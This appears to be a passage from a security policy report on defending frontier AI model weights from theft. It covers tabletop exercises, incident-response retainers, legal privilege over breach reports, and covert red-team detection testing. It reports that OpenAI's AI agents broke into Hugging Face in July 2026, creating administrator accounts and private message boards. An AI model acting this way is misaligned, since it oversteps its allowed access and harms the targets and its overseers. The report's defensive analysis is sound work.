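| 8 | The transfer began six hours before the first call, and the intruder has created a second account | How widely to search, and which outsiders to call in | Network records; new accounts; a list of every copy of the checkpoint | Whether players look beyond the known account and correct their estimate of the loss |
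| 24 | The intruder shrank the checkpoint to 250 gigabytes before sending anything | Whether to treat the whole model as stolen and tell the board and the government | The size of the shrunken file; the total amount of data sent | Whether players abandon their earlier conclusion and state how sure they are |
| 72 | Someone online offers the model for sale and posts some of its numbers as proof | What to say publicly; whether to reconnect the cluster | A comparison with the real weights; proof that the intruder has no access left | Whether the statement matches the findings; whether the evidence supports reconnecting |

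The facilitator also needs to know how much data has left at each point. Suppose the intruder sends 100 megabits per second, or 45 gigabytes an hour. The full terabyte would take about 22 hours. Because the transfer began six hours before the first call, the amount sent by hour *t* is

45 × (6 + *t*) gigabytes.

The loss is 270 gigabytes at hour 0, 360 at hour 2 and 630 at hour 8. If nobody cuts the connection, the whole checkpoint is lost soon after hour 16. The facilitator can therefore make the loss depend on what the players decide. For example, a group that argues for six hours about the cost of stopping the training run loses another 270 gigabytes.

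A group that cuts the connection at hour 2 may be fairly pleased that only 36% of the checkpoint has left, but the fact revealed at hour 24 should change that. If the checkpoint uses 16 bits for each weight, reducing this to the 4 bits that RAND warns about leaves a file of 250 gigabytes. At 45 gigabytes an hour, that file finished transferring about 27 minutes before the first call, so no decision in the exercise could have prevented its theft. The observer should still credit the players for acting quickly at hour 2, since the intruder might have been sending the full file. The after-action report should record that the company has to detect and stop such a transfer within about five and a half hours.

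The hour 72 comparison can be similarly misleading because the shrunken weights will not match the originals exactly. Investigators need to shrink their own copy in the same way before comparing. A company that skips this step might wrongly announce that the sample is fake.

The observer could give each decision one point if the person who made it had the authority to, one if it rested on the right evidence, and one if it met a deadline set in advance, such as 15 minutes for the call at hour 0 and 30 for the order at hour 2. It is better to report the five scores separately than to add them up, because a company could score 12 out of 15 with no points for the order at hour 2, which is the decision that stops the data leaving.

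Companies can also choose an easy scenario and grade their own performance. Kathy Hsu's FedScoop commentary *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) proposes shared exercise criteria for government agencies and infrastructure operators. Shared criteria would help at least as much in assessing frontier developers, because an assessor could give several companies the same scenario and compare the results.

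Real intruders may also move much faster than the one in this example. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites research by the security company Elastic in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. Elastic sells defensive tools and so benefits from alarming figures, but even an hour would be too short for the meeting many companies would want before a shutdown. In the same article, CISA urges organisations to exercise their plans regularly and name the people authorised to contain an attack. A second run of the exercise could compress the first eight hours into twenty minutes to show which actions the night staff can take without asking anyone.

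### Whether exercises improve real responses

Research on tabletop exercises is weaker than their popularity suggests. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda et al., 2024) surveyed academic work on the exercises to help university computing teachers, examining 140 papers and selecting 14 for detailed review. Research on how students learn cannot show whether the exercises help a security team stop a theft sooner.

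Medicine and public health have more experience with exercises. The scoping review *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* sorts outcomes using the Kirkpatrick model, which separates what participants thought of the training, what they learned, whether they behaved differently at work and whether results improved. An assessor of AI companies cares most about behavior and results, but participants' opinions and learning are much easier to measure.

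*Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control*, a review of earlier studies, covers a tabletop program for health departments. The facilitators gave it 4.3, presumably out of 5, for increasing their capacity to respond, and 90% of the people tested got every knowledge question right. These are good results for a training course, but people who have just spent a day on an exercise may overrate it, and a test with so many perfect scores cannot distinguish well-prepared people from adequate ones. The review also covers an Irish exercise with more than 200 participants, where observers reported problems using the communication plans in real time and warned about confusion over roles. Such observations are probably more useful than the ratings, because the organisers can act on them.

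Some studies use better measures. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* summarises work by Syahirul Alim and colleagues, who tested participants before and after training, used a checklist to observe them during disaster exercises, and interviewed them. The researchers concluded that the program improved preparedness. However, the checklist measured performance in an exercise rather than in a disaster, and the summary mentions no comparison group.

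*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* comes closer to what an assessor needs, since it looks at what exercises contributed to the response to a real attack. Even with that design, it is hard to tell whether exercises improved the response, because the staff who attend them may already be keener or better trained. How to score an exercise is also uncertain. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* concludes that, for lack of research, nobody knows whether the techniques for assessing exercises are effective.

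Exercises plausibly help security teams in some of the same ways, especially by reducing confusion over roles. But a theft of model weights may leave only an unusual log entry, making it much harder to notice than the emergencies an ambulance service responds to. There are also too few frontier developers, and too few known thefts, to compare companies that hold exercises with those that don't. Assessors will have to rely on weaker evidence, such as whether a company fixes the faults it finds and whether it responds faster over time to scenarios it hasn't seen before.

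### The case for AI-specific exercises

*AI Security Priorities*, the July 2026 agenda that ranked incident response playbooks third on cost-effectiveness, argues that model theft, tampering with models and misaligned behaviour "fall largely outside existing frameworks", while data leaks and privacy breaches fit established practice. Gekker and colleagues propose tabletop and operational exercises on model theft, along with standard playbooks for developers, for companies that use the models and for regulators. They also want empirical studies and operational exercises to validate the playbooks before companies adopt them widely.

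For the ranking, fourteen people at a workshop scored the priorities, and seven other experts judged how difficult each would be. The cost-effectiveness score combined importance with the effort required and how much others were already doing. Incident response was not in the top ten for importance, so it ranked high because it seemed to require fairly little effort or to be neglected. The claim about gaps in existing frameworks came later, from the experts who wrote the individual sections. Incident response is not among the recommendations that the conflict-of-interest statement lists as matching Irregular's services.

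The agenda somewhat overstates how unusual model theft is. Copying weights is data theft, and responders would use familiar methods, such as tracing accounts, saving logs and blocking connections. After the CISA exercise, josephtlucas asked whether AI incidents were so different, and thought existing processes in each field could probably adapt. General methods for exercises also exist. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) cites a NIST guide to exercise programs and a 2026 methodology from the EU's cybersecurity agency.

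Still, a general data-breach exercise would miss several decisions in the worked example, probably including whether 360 gigabytes of a one-terabyte file is a useless fragment or a complete model, and who may stop a training run on another company's machines. The examples in the agenda don't address these decisions either. Gekker and colleagues suggest that playbooks cover when to freeze fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), cut off customers' access or return to an earlier version. Those steps help if someone has tampered with a model or is misusing it through the developer's service, but they do nothing about a copy on someone else's computer. Weight theft would need its own section in the playbook, which the exercises could help developers write.

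### Decisions and detection

The main criticism of tabletop exercises is that they skip detection. Each exercise begins with an alert, so a company could hold excellent exercises every quarter and still fail to notice a real intrusion. josephtlucas thought defenders make significant gains in detection, and advised companies to assume that intruders will get in and to reduce the time needed to notice them.

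Defenders of tabletop exercises can argue that an alarm does little good if managers dispute who owns the problem or a neocloud waits for permission that nobody knows how to give. Some of OpenAI's failures in the July 2026 intrusion were also failures of decision-making. Better sensors will not fix these problems, and discovering them in an exercise does much less harm than discovering them during a theft.

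Both points are right, and how much an exercise is worth depends on how well the company already detects intrusions. Take the invented chances of 0.8 for escalation and 0.7 for containment from the earlier calculation. If a company detects only 30% of intrusions, it stops

0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168,

or about 17% of them. Exercises that somehow made escalation and containment perfect would raise this to 30%. At a company that detects 90%, the same improvement would raise the share from about 50% to 90%. A company with poor detection should therefore hold an exercise or two, because they are cheap, but spend most of its effort on monitoring.

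An exercise can also reveal some detection problems if the facilitator asks players to back up their answers. When a player says "we would see that in the network logs", the facilitator can ask them to open last Tuesday's logs and find a transfer of similar size. If they can't, or if the neocloud has the logs and nobody at the developer can get them before Monday, the company has found a problem in its real systems. This check still doesn't show whether anyone would have looked at the logs without a prompt, which only an unannounced live test can show.

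## Outside response firms on retainer

At hour 8 of the worked exercise, the players had to decide which outsiders to call in. A company can settle this beforehand by signing a retainer, a contract that secures an outside firm's help if an incident occurs. A retainer can provide anything from a phone number and a price list to a team that already has accounts on the company's systems.

### What a retainer buys

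A retainer can guarantee how soon the firm will respond, but what that means depends on what counts as a response. A four-hour guarantee might mean that an investigator is reading the company's logs within four hours, or only that someone has phoned back. In both cases the four hours start when the company calls, so a retainer doesn't help detect an incident sooner unless the firm also monitors the company's network.

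Agreeing fees and terms in advance saves some time. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 69 people, mostly incident responders, insurers and lawyers, about how American companies handle breaches. One responder said, "You don't want to spend time during incident response negotiating with the firm." Even with a contract template, the parties still have to negotiate how many sites and machines the firm will investigate.

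Insurance can undo this preparation. Insurers keep lists of response firms whose fees they will pay, and they ask policyholders to report incidents to a hotline, whose operator recommends firms from the list. A company that prefers another firm needs the insurer to add it when the company buys the policy. Otherwise the company may learn during a theft that its insurer will not pay for the firm it has on retainer.

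The firm's knowledge of the company's systems is harder to secure by contract, because it belongs to particular employees, who can leave. A participant in a workshop held by Woods and colleagues claimed that one response firm had lost 46% of its workforce to competitors. Monitoring tools are most useful if the company installs them early, since they cannot record what an intruder did before they were installed. Access rights also need to be settled early, especially if the developer rents machines from a neocloud, because it cannot give investigators permission to examine machines that it only rents.

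Suppose that a firm needs 24 hours to agree a contract, 12 to get accounts and logs, 12 to install its tools and 24 to learn how the storage network works, one after another. That makes 72 hours. A retainer that fixes only fees and terms removes the first 24 and leaves 48. At the 45 gigabytes an hour of the worked exercise, an intruder could meanwhile send

45 × 48 = 2,160 gigabytes,

or more than twice the full checkpoint. Even a firm that started within minutes would have been too late for the 250-gigabyte copy, which had gone before the first call. The company's own night staff therefore need to be able to cut the connection. An outside firm is more useful for the work that follows, such as finding the intruder's second account and establishing what left the network.

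A real retainer can also go unused in the first days of an incident. Capital One, a US bank, signed a master agreement with Mandiant, a cybersecurity consulting firm, in November 2015 and renewed the details in January 2019. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020), the bank confirmed a breach in July 2019, hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton on July 20 and signed a new agreement with Mandiant and the lawyers on July 24. Mandiant did no work on the breach before that, so the bank waited at least four days for a response it had been paying to get quickly. The delay may have done little harm because the breach dated from March, but four days is far too long if someone is still copying out a model.

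### Outside firms in the July 2026 intrusion

OpenAI and Hugging Face both used outside firms after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In its technical report that August, OpenAI listed CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, among "third-party experts retained to assist counsel". It also named CrowdStrike among the advisers it had hired to validate key findings and help identify changes to its technology, policies and procedures.

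"Retained" here means hired, and does not imply a retainer signed before the incident. Neither passage gives the contract's date or specifies whether OpenAI or its lawyers signed it. OpenAI mentions the validation work while describing what it did after discovering the incident, which suggests that this assignment began afterwards, but a company that already had a retainer could describe the work in the same way.

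OpenAI's own staff seem to have done the most urgent work. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and shut down the agents' message boards. OpenAI does not credit CrowdStrike with any of this. A retainer would probably not have brought help sooner. On-call staff had investigated an alert on June 27 and advised that nobody needed to stop the evaluation, and companies do not usually call a response firm about something they have decided is not an emergency.

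Hugging Face wrote in *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) that it was working with "outside cybersecurity forensic specialists" to investigate an intrusion and review its policies. It did not name the specialists or say when they started. It had detected the intrusion earlier that week, so they were involved within about four days. That timing is consistent with either a retainer or a quickly arranged contract.

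Hugging Face described much of the analysis as its own. Its AI agents went through a log of more than 17,000 events, and it claimed to have done in hours what usually takes days. It had first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own computers. The same filters could interrupt a response firm's investigation, and a firm that uses hosted models would also send its client's secrets to another company. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline that Hugo Larcher, Adrien Carreira and others posted on July 27, again describes investigating with GLM-5.2. The specialists may have contributed a great deal, but these descriptions don't show how much.

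### Why lawyers hire the firm

OpenAI's reference to experts assisting counsel fits a common American practice. CrowdStrike has said that lawyers directed 50 percent of its investigations in 2020, according to Lawfare's *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?*

The main reason is confidentiality. A company that suffers a breach may be sued, and in a US lawsuit the other side can demand relevant documents, including a report on what the company did wrong. Two legal protections may let the company withhold such a report. Attorney-client privilege covers communications with consultants whom lawyers rely on to give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect litigation. Neither makes the underlying facts secret, so a company can publish its own account of a breach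 while withholding the investigators' report.

Lawyers also do other useful work, such as advising a company on whom it has to notify. But most of the lawyers Woods and colleagues interviewed accepted that routing communications through them made the response somewhat less efficient. The study did not measure the effect on containment times.

Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, advised companies in June 2026 to choose their lawyers and forensic investigator before an incident, and to consider hiring the investigator through a three-party agreement. Signing that agreement in advance could have spared Capital One its four-day wait, but it could also weaken a company's claim to confidentiality. When Dominion Dental, a dental insurer, made such an agreement almost a year before discovering a breach, a court refused to protect the resulting report.

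### The Capital One ruling

Capital One's agreement of July 24 covered the same services as the old contract, but Mandiant would now work under the lawyers' direction and deliver its report to them. Customers suing the bank asked for the report. On May 26, 2020, a magistrate judge ordered the bank to produce it (Willkie, *Capital One ordered to produce forensic report of data breach investigation*, 2020). The bank objected, but the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia upheld the order.

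The court's test had two parts. Litigation had to be a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report, which nobody disputed. Capital One also had to show that Mandiant would not have written essentially the same report without the prospect of litigation, which it failed to do. The old and new contracts were nearly identical, and Mandiant's first payments came from the existing retainer. The report had also gone to the bank's board, its financial regulators, its outside auditor and dozens of employees.

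A company that prepares well therefore creates evidence that a breach report is ordinary business. JD Supra, a legal publisher, described this as a conflict of incentives that simple precautions might resolve. One precaution is to replace the existing contract with a new one once an incident begins. Woods and colleagues found that this was usual when the response firm was already monitoring the client. A minority of lawyers preferred to hire a different firm, which may strengthen the legal claim, but the company then loses the knowledge and access it paid for.

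The ruling required Capital One to give Mandiant's report to the plaintiffs under a protective order, not to release it publicly. Outsiders may well have learned less about breaches since then, because lawyers responded by asking for fewer reports. In an interview with Woods and colleagues, one lawyer said the share of their investigations that produced a written report had fallen from about 75 percent before the ruling to 25 percent or less. A responder estimated that clients requested a formal report in under 5 percent of cases. These are individual estimates, but responders and lawyers described the same trend. Even a written report may be vague. One responder recalled a long argument over whether a report could include the words "the server was vulnerable".

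A district court's ruling does not bind other courts, and some have protected breach reports. After a breach at the retailer Target, one team worked for the company's lawyers while a second ran a separate investigation, without legal protection, into how the breach had happened. A court protected much of the first team's work. A developer could copy this arrangement and share the second team's findings with an assessor, but the Virginia court warned that a parallel investigation was only one factor in such cases.

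OpenAI's report shows that a company can involve lawyers and still publish a lot of detail. But OpenAI chose what to include. The phrase "to validate key findings" describes only CrowdStrike's assignment, so readers cannot tell from it which findings the firm checked or whether it disputed any.

### Examining GPU clusters

Developers train and run models on GPU clusters, large groups of linked AI chips. An investigator used to office networks may not know what normal activity looks like there, since training jobs regularly move huge files between machines. Restarting a job to get the cluster working again may also erase the contents of a chip's memory.

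But much of the surrounding software is ordinary. OpenAI's agents moved through a software package server, Linux machines and Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many computers. A competent general response firm should understand all of these. OpenAI's use of CrowdStrike is some evidence that general firms can help with incidents in research systems. It is weaker evidence that CrowdStrike could trace stolen weights through a training cluster, which was not its task.

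CrowdStrike (2025) advertises a security assessment for AI systems, launched in August 2025, and AI red-teaming services, introduced in 2024. These descriptions come from the vendor itself. Finding weaknesses in a system also requires different skills from reconstructing a theft.

Insurers do not seem to select response firms strongly for rare technical skills. They mostly judge firms from lawyers' oral reports, and one workshop participant thought customer service mattered more than "a very elite technical team" for most claims. That may be right for an ordinary company hit by ransomware. An AI developer would learn more about its retained firm from a rehearsal in which the developer copies a dummy checkpoint out of a real cluster and asks the firm to work out which file left, when, and through which account.

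### Firms that also sell security tools

On September 2, 2026, a week after OpenAI published its technical report, CrowdStrike (2026) announced an expanded partnership with OpenAI. CrowdStrike's software would monitor OpenAI's Codex agents on customers' systems, and CrowdStrike would use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber model in its own services. Because this was an expansion, the companies were probably already partners while CrowdStrike was checking OpenAI's findings.

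The announcement is not evidence that OpenAI protects its research systems with CrowdStrike's tools, so CrowdStrike may not have been reviewing a failure of its own product. But it had a commercial reason not to embarrass OpenAI. Other developers could face the same conflict of interest, because CrowdStrike says it works with the world's leading frontier AI providers and has also used an Anthropic model. However, having several such partners might make CrowdStrike less dependent on any one of them.

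The conflict is worse when a firm's own software has missed the intruder, because the firm has a reason to blame the client's settings. The firm may also profit from what it recommends. Woods and colleagues found that some responders received a sales fee when clients kept a detection product after the investigation. But an existing supplier already has access and knows the network, which saves time during an incident.

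A company can get much of this benefit by splitting the work. Its usual supplier helps with containment, and a firm that sells it nothing else later reviews why the defences failed. The second firm may need a week to learn the systems, but a week's delay does little harm at that stage. CrowdStrike itself hired two outside software security vendors to review its code after its faulty update crashed millions of Windows machines in July 2024, according to Help Net Security's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage*. It did not name the vendors, so nobody outside the company could judge their independence.

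OpenAI also brought in two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Breached.company, a small security news site, reports that neither took payment. They reviewed how the models had behaved, so their work does not replace an independent review of OpenAI's network security.

### Questions for an assessor

An assessor should ask for evidence with each answer, because a company can truthfully claim to have a retainer that would barely help.

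| Question | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| How soon will a qualified investigator start work? | The contract's definition of a response; times from earlier calls at night |
| What can the firm see and do in its first hour? | Working accounts; a list of tools already on the clusters; written permission from any neocloud |
| Who may call the firm, and about what? | Written criteria; the names of night staff who can call without asking an executive |
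| Do the lawyers or the insurer have to approve anything first? | A signed agreement with the lawyers; the insurer's written approval of the firm |
| Can these particular investigators trace stolen weights? | Their names and experience; the results of a rehearsal with a dummy checkpoint |
| Which AI models will they use? | A test with real attack commands; proof of where the models run |
| What else does the firm sell to the company, or buy from it? | A list of contracts and partnerships; the name of a separate firm for the later review |
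| Who will see the findings? | A commitment to write down causes and fixes; a list of recipients outside the legal team |

The assessor can check several of these answers with one drill. At 3 a.m. on a Saturday, a night engineer calls the firm, explains that this is a test and asks an investigator to find the previous hour's outgoing traffic from a particular storage server. If the investigator is still waiting for a password on Monday, the retainer would provide little help in the first two days of a real incident.

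## Detection tested by red teams

A drill that begins with a call to a response firm can measure how quickly the firm responds, but not whether anyone at the developer would have noticed a theft and made the call. To test that, a company has to let someone attack its systems without warning the people who guard them. Financial regulators in the UK and the EU have detailed schemes for testing banks this way, and AI developers could copy much of what the regulators have published.

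### Finding flaws and noticing intruders

"Red-teaming" can mean very different things at an AI company. In 2025, for example, experts at the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse by looking for universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that reliably get past a model's safeguards. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. This tested whether a user could get dangerous help from a model, not whether OpenAI would notice an intruder in its network.

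A search for vulnerabilities is more relevant to theft, but it also leaves detection untested. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a search that involved more than 250 people and covered more than 100 service areas. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. OpenAI also reports a false-positive rate of 0.81% after its AI agents had tried to reproduce suspected flaws in running software. Fixing flaws leaves attackers fewer ways in, but none of these figures measures how quickly OpenAI would notice someone who got in anyway, perhaps with a stolen password rather than through a software flaw.

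A detection test records which of the attackers' actions the defenders noticed, when they noticed them, and what they did next. Its result can be the opposite of a prevention test's result for the same attack. If the testers reach the model weights but the night staff cut them off 20 minutes later, the company has a flaw to fix but its detection is fairly good. If they spend six weeks in the network unseen, detection has failed, even if prevention kept them from the weights.

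Tests should be kept secret from defenders because they look harder when they expect an attack. The European Commission gives this reason in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets detailed rules for testing banks and other financial institutions. The regulation also distinguishes these tests from ordinary penetration tests, which often examine a single system and don't assess how an attack would unfold across a whole organisation and its staff.

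### How regulators test banks

In the UK, the Bank of England and other regulators run a programme called CBEST, in which testers attack the live systems of major financial institutions. The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes a similar framework, TIBER-EU, which national authorities can adopt. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected institutions to undergo such tests at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*. DORA takes precedence over TIBER-EU where the two differ, as the ECB (2025) notes in its guide for large banks.

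Under the DORA rules, a test begins when the authority notifies the bank. The bank forms a small control team to manage the test and gives the test a code name. The security staff, known as the blue team, are not supposed to know about it. Within six months, the bank submits a list of its critical functions, the systems behind them and the "flags" that the attackers will try to reach. Its board must approve the list.

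An outside threat intelligence provider then studies who might attack the bank and what they could learn about it, such as passwords for sale or details that employees have posted online. This usually takes about four weeks. The head of the control team chooses at least three attack scenarios, of which at most one may rest on a speculative future threat. The provider's report must include scenarios that compromise the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. For an AI developer, the theft of model weights would be an obvious confidentiality scenario.

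Once the control team and the authority have approved the testers' plan, the testers attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks and report to both at least weekly. Real intruders have more time and fewer legal limits, so if the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) advises against giving the testers the flag itself or turning off security controls.

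Leg-ups let a 12-week test reach the later stages of an attack, but they make the results harder to interpret. If the testers fail to break into a developer's network, receive an employee account and then copy a dummy checkpoint without anyone noticing, the company learns that it would probably miss a thief with a valid account, but not how likely a thief is to obtain one. The rules require the testers' report to list every leg-up, so readers can tell which steps the testers completed without help.

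When a staff member spots the attack, the control team proposes a way to continue the test in secret, and the authority's test managers review it. As a last resort, the testers may continue with the blue team's knowledge, for example through "catch-and-release", in which the defenders catch the testers and then let them resume. The first detection is still a fair measurement, but by the later ones the defenders know that an attack is under way. The control team may also intercept an alarm before it reaches the chief executive. The test then measures detection but only part of escalation and containment.

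The blue team learns about the test only when the attack phase ends. The testers have four weeks to report what they did, and the blue team has up to ten weeks from the end of the attack phase to report which actions it detected, with the matching log entries. The ECB expects both reports to include a timeline. Under its *Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), the blue team's timeline should show its actions alongside the testers', so an assessor could calculate the detection delay for each step.

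An assessor should still read the blue team's report carefully, because the defenders write it after receiving the attackers' report and can search their logs for traces of each step that nobody noticed at the time. A log entry proves only that a system recorded the action, so to prove detection the assessor needs the time of the alert and the time when a person first acted on it.

The two teams then replay the attack together, and the bank writes a remediation plan that gives a cause and a responsible person or department for each fault. The authority then issues an attestation that records, among other things, the dates, the scope and whether the bank used its own employees as testers. The attestation gives no grade, and the ECB describes the tests as having no "pass or fail". An AI developer that adopted this kind of test could therefore truthfully announce that it had completed one even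 if it had detected nothing.

The authority's involvement makes these tests more independent than most private ones. The bank chooses its testers, but the authority can block a firm that doesn't meet the requirements, which include five references from earlier work and a manager with at least five years' experience. Banks may use internal testers if the authority approves, but must hire external testers for every third test.

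### What the bank tests found

The latest CBEST findings suggest that even closely supervised institutions struggle with detection. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), which covers 13 assessments, reports that some institutions had poorly tuned monitoring and were less able to notice an attack in its early stages. There were also weaknesses in detecting data exfiltration. Where institutions did not inspect network traffic properly, attackers could hide in seemingly legitimate traffic or open outgoing connections from unmonitored devices.

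A developer would need these abilities to stop a theft of model weights. The comparison is imperfect, because a stolen customer database is usually much smaller than a frontier model and so easier to hide. But a research cluster moves large files all day, and its routines are less settled than a bank's. We therefore can't use banks' results to estimate how often developers would miss a theft, but they do weaken the assumption that a large security budget guarantees detection.

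The Bank of England does not say how many of the 13 institutions had each weakness, or give any detection rates or times. It reports 469 successful tactics, about 36 per assessment, but this count cannot be converted into a detection rate because a tactic can succeed and still trigger an alarm, and the Bank does not give the total number of attempts.

The institutions also rated their own threat intelligence, meaning their ability to collect and use information about attackers. On average, they rated themselves above their targets in every area, and most considered day-to-day operations their strongest. Threat intelligence is a separate skill from detection, so these scores don't contradict the test results. Still, the self-assessments alone would have given a reader a more favourable impression than the self-assessments and the red teams' findings together.

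The problems seem to be persistent. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* had already named detection and response as an area to focus on. In Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences*, Carl Hunt of the consultancy Beyond Blue said that many of the issues had endured for years. The tests may have improved individual institutions even though the same problems kept appearing across the group, particularly if different institutions took part each year. But the repetition is a reason to ask a developer for evidence that it fixed the problems its last test revealed.

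### OpenAI's tests by SpecterOps

In *Security on the Path to AGI*, posted on March 26, 2025, OpenAI announced a partnership with SpecterOps. SpecterOps, which specialises in imitating attackers, would test OpenAI's defences through "realistic simulated attacks" on its corporate, cloud and production environments. OpenAI called the assessments continuous and said they helped it find vulnerabilities, improve detection and strengthen its response.

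This is better evidence than a general assurance that security is a priority, because OpenAI named the tester and the kinds of systems tested. It did not mention research or training clusters, although its list may have been incomplete. It also gave no detection rate, detection time or number of tests, and did not say whether its defenders knew about the attacks or whether SpecterOps tried to reach model weights. The description fits both a covert test like the banks' and a series of exercises in which attackers and defenders worked together. Either could improve security, but only a covert test would show how OpenAI's staff perform without warning.

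A possible drawback of continuous red teaming is that staff who face it every month may start to assume that a strange alert is another test. A company can guard against this by requiring staff to contain every intrusion before telling them whether it was real.

SpecterOps has other ties to OpenAI. In 2025, OpenAI said the two companies were also working on training material to improve its models' security skills. In *SpecterOps and OpenAI* (2026), Jared Atkinson, SpecterOps' chief technology officer, announced that the firm had joined OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program and would build OpenAI's technology into its own services. SpecterOps therefore has much the same conflict of interest as CrowdStrike, although none of this shows that it went easy on OpenAI, and red teams generally have a professional interest in breaking in. OpenAI did not mention any outside authority that approved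 the plans or saw the results.

The Bank of England strongly encourages institutions to change testers between CBEST assessments, partly because different firms use different techniques. OpenAI could do the same and still keep SpecterOps, for example by hiring a second firm for an occasional covert test. Any results from 2025 would also be out of date, especially because OpenAI has greatly expanded its monitoring of AI agents since the July 2026 intrusion, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

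### How fast the response has to be

A detection time is useful only when compared with the time a thief needs. Copying one terabyte takes about 2 hours and 47 minutes at 100 megabytes a second, or about 11.6 days at 1 megabyte a second, and the whole response has to finish before the copying does. Compression shortens the time a thief needs (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*), so a company should treat these figures as upper limits.

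Suppose a red team starts copying a one-terabyte dummy checkpoint at 2 a.m. at 100 megabytes a second. An analyst recognises the transfer as an intrusion at 3:30 and at 3:50 reaches a manager who can order a shutdown. The connection is cut at 4:20, 140 minutes after the copying began and about 27 minutes before it would have finished. By then, 840 gigabytes have left. A report that the company "detected and contained the attack" would be accurate but would omit how close the response came to failing.

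Brown and colleagues model a theft mathematically and count the attack as a failure if the defender detects it before the copy is complete. This definition is generous to the defender, who must still stop the transfer. In the example above, a company that noticed the transfer at 4:30 would have detected it in time by this definition, but would have had only about 17 minutes to find the manager and cut the connection.

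For each detection, a red-team report should give both the time since the testers first got in and the time since they began copying the weights, because an intruder has to reach the weights before copying them. The weak early detection in the CBEST findings matters partly because it leaves defenders less time to stop an intruder before copying begins.

An average response time can hide failures. If a company takes one hour to stop each of nine test copies and ten hours to stop the tenth, its average is 1.9 hours. That is less than the 2 hours and 47 minutes needed to copy the whole file, but in one test out of ten the thief would have got all of it. The share of tests in which the company finished in time is a more useful figure to report.

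Tests also need to cover different copying speeds. A company that stops a copy running at 100 megabytes a second within 20 minutes could still miss one running at 1 megabyte a second for two weeks, by which time the copy would be complete.

### How many tests would be enough

The 29 detections in a row that a company needs to support a 90% claim come from a general calculation. If a company misses a proportion *m* of attacks, and the tests are independent, the chance that it detects all *n* of them is

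(1 − *m*)^*n*.

To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5% and solve for *m*:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. A company with a higher miss rate would have less than a 5% chance of detecting every test.

| Tests, all detected | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
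| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A bank that detected all three scenarios in a DORA test could therefore still miss more than half of such attacks. At the minimum pace of three scenarios every three years, it would need about 299 years to support a claim that it misses no more than 1%. A developer could test more often, but no organization could feasibly run 299 covert 12-week campaigns.

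If a company detects 29 attacks out of 30 instead of all 30, the upper bound on its miss rate rises from 9.5% to about 15%. A company that wants a good score therefore has a reason to classify a miss as an invalid test, so an assessor should ask how many tests it started as well as how many it counted.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that the miss rate stays the same. Thirty attempts by the same testers, using the same technique against the same night shift, may provide little more information than one. The 469 tactics in the CBEST findings are not independent either, because those within an assessment targeted the same institution and success at one often made the next possible. If the company improves its monitoring after each test, its security benefits, but a large sample becomes harder to build up because the early results no longer reflect its current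 defences.

### Attackers who adapt

The larger problem is that a real thief does not choose a method at random. Suppose there are ten routes to a developer's weights, and the developer detects every attack on nine of them and none on the tenth. Red teams that choose routes at random would measure a detection rate of about 90%. A thief who discovers the unmonitored route will use it every time, so the detection rate against that thief is zero.

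Ten random tests would all avoid the bad route with probability

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35,

so a company with this gap would have about a one-in-three chance of a perfect record. Thirty random tests would reduce that to about 4%. But red teams don't choose at random either. If the rules forbid the tenth route, perhaps because it runs through a supplier that refused to take part, even a thousand tests would not reveal it.

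Thieves can also try again. A company that detects 90% of attempts would miss at least one of ten independent attempts about 65% of the time. But a miss rate from separate tests doesn't account for how each side might adapt in practice. The attacker might learn from each failure, or the company might respond to the first attempt by closing off the others. The Bank of England notes that attackers may skip steps, repeat stages or change tactics in real time.

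Good testing can reduce the problem. Threat intelligence directs the red team towards methods that real attackers use, and changing testers brings in people with different habits. The EU rules also allow pooled tests, in which several institutions that share a technology supplier are tested together and at least one scenario includes the supplier's systems. Developers that rent from the same neocloud could arrange similar tests, which would make it harder to leave out attacks through the neocloud.

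A company could also give its testers details of the monitoring system, which the outside team that RAND recommends at SL3 would have, and ask them to look for the least protected route. Detecting that team once would be more convincing than detecting a team without those details several times. It still wouldn't establish a detection rate that would hold against a foreign intelligence service, which might know of a route that neither the company nor its testers had considered.

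### Combining large and small tests

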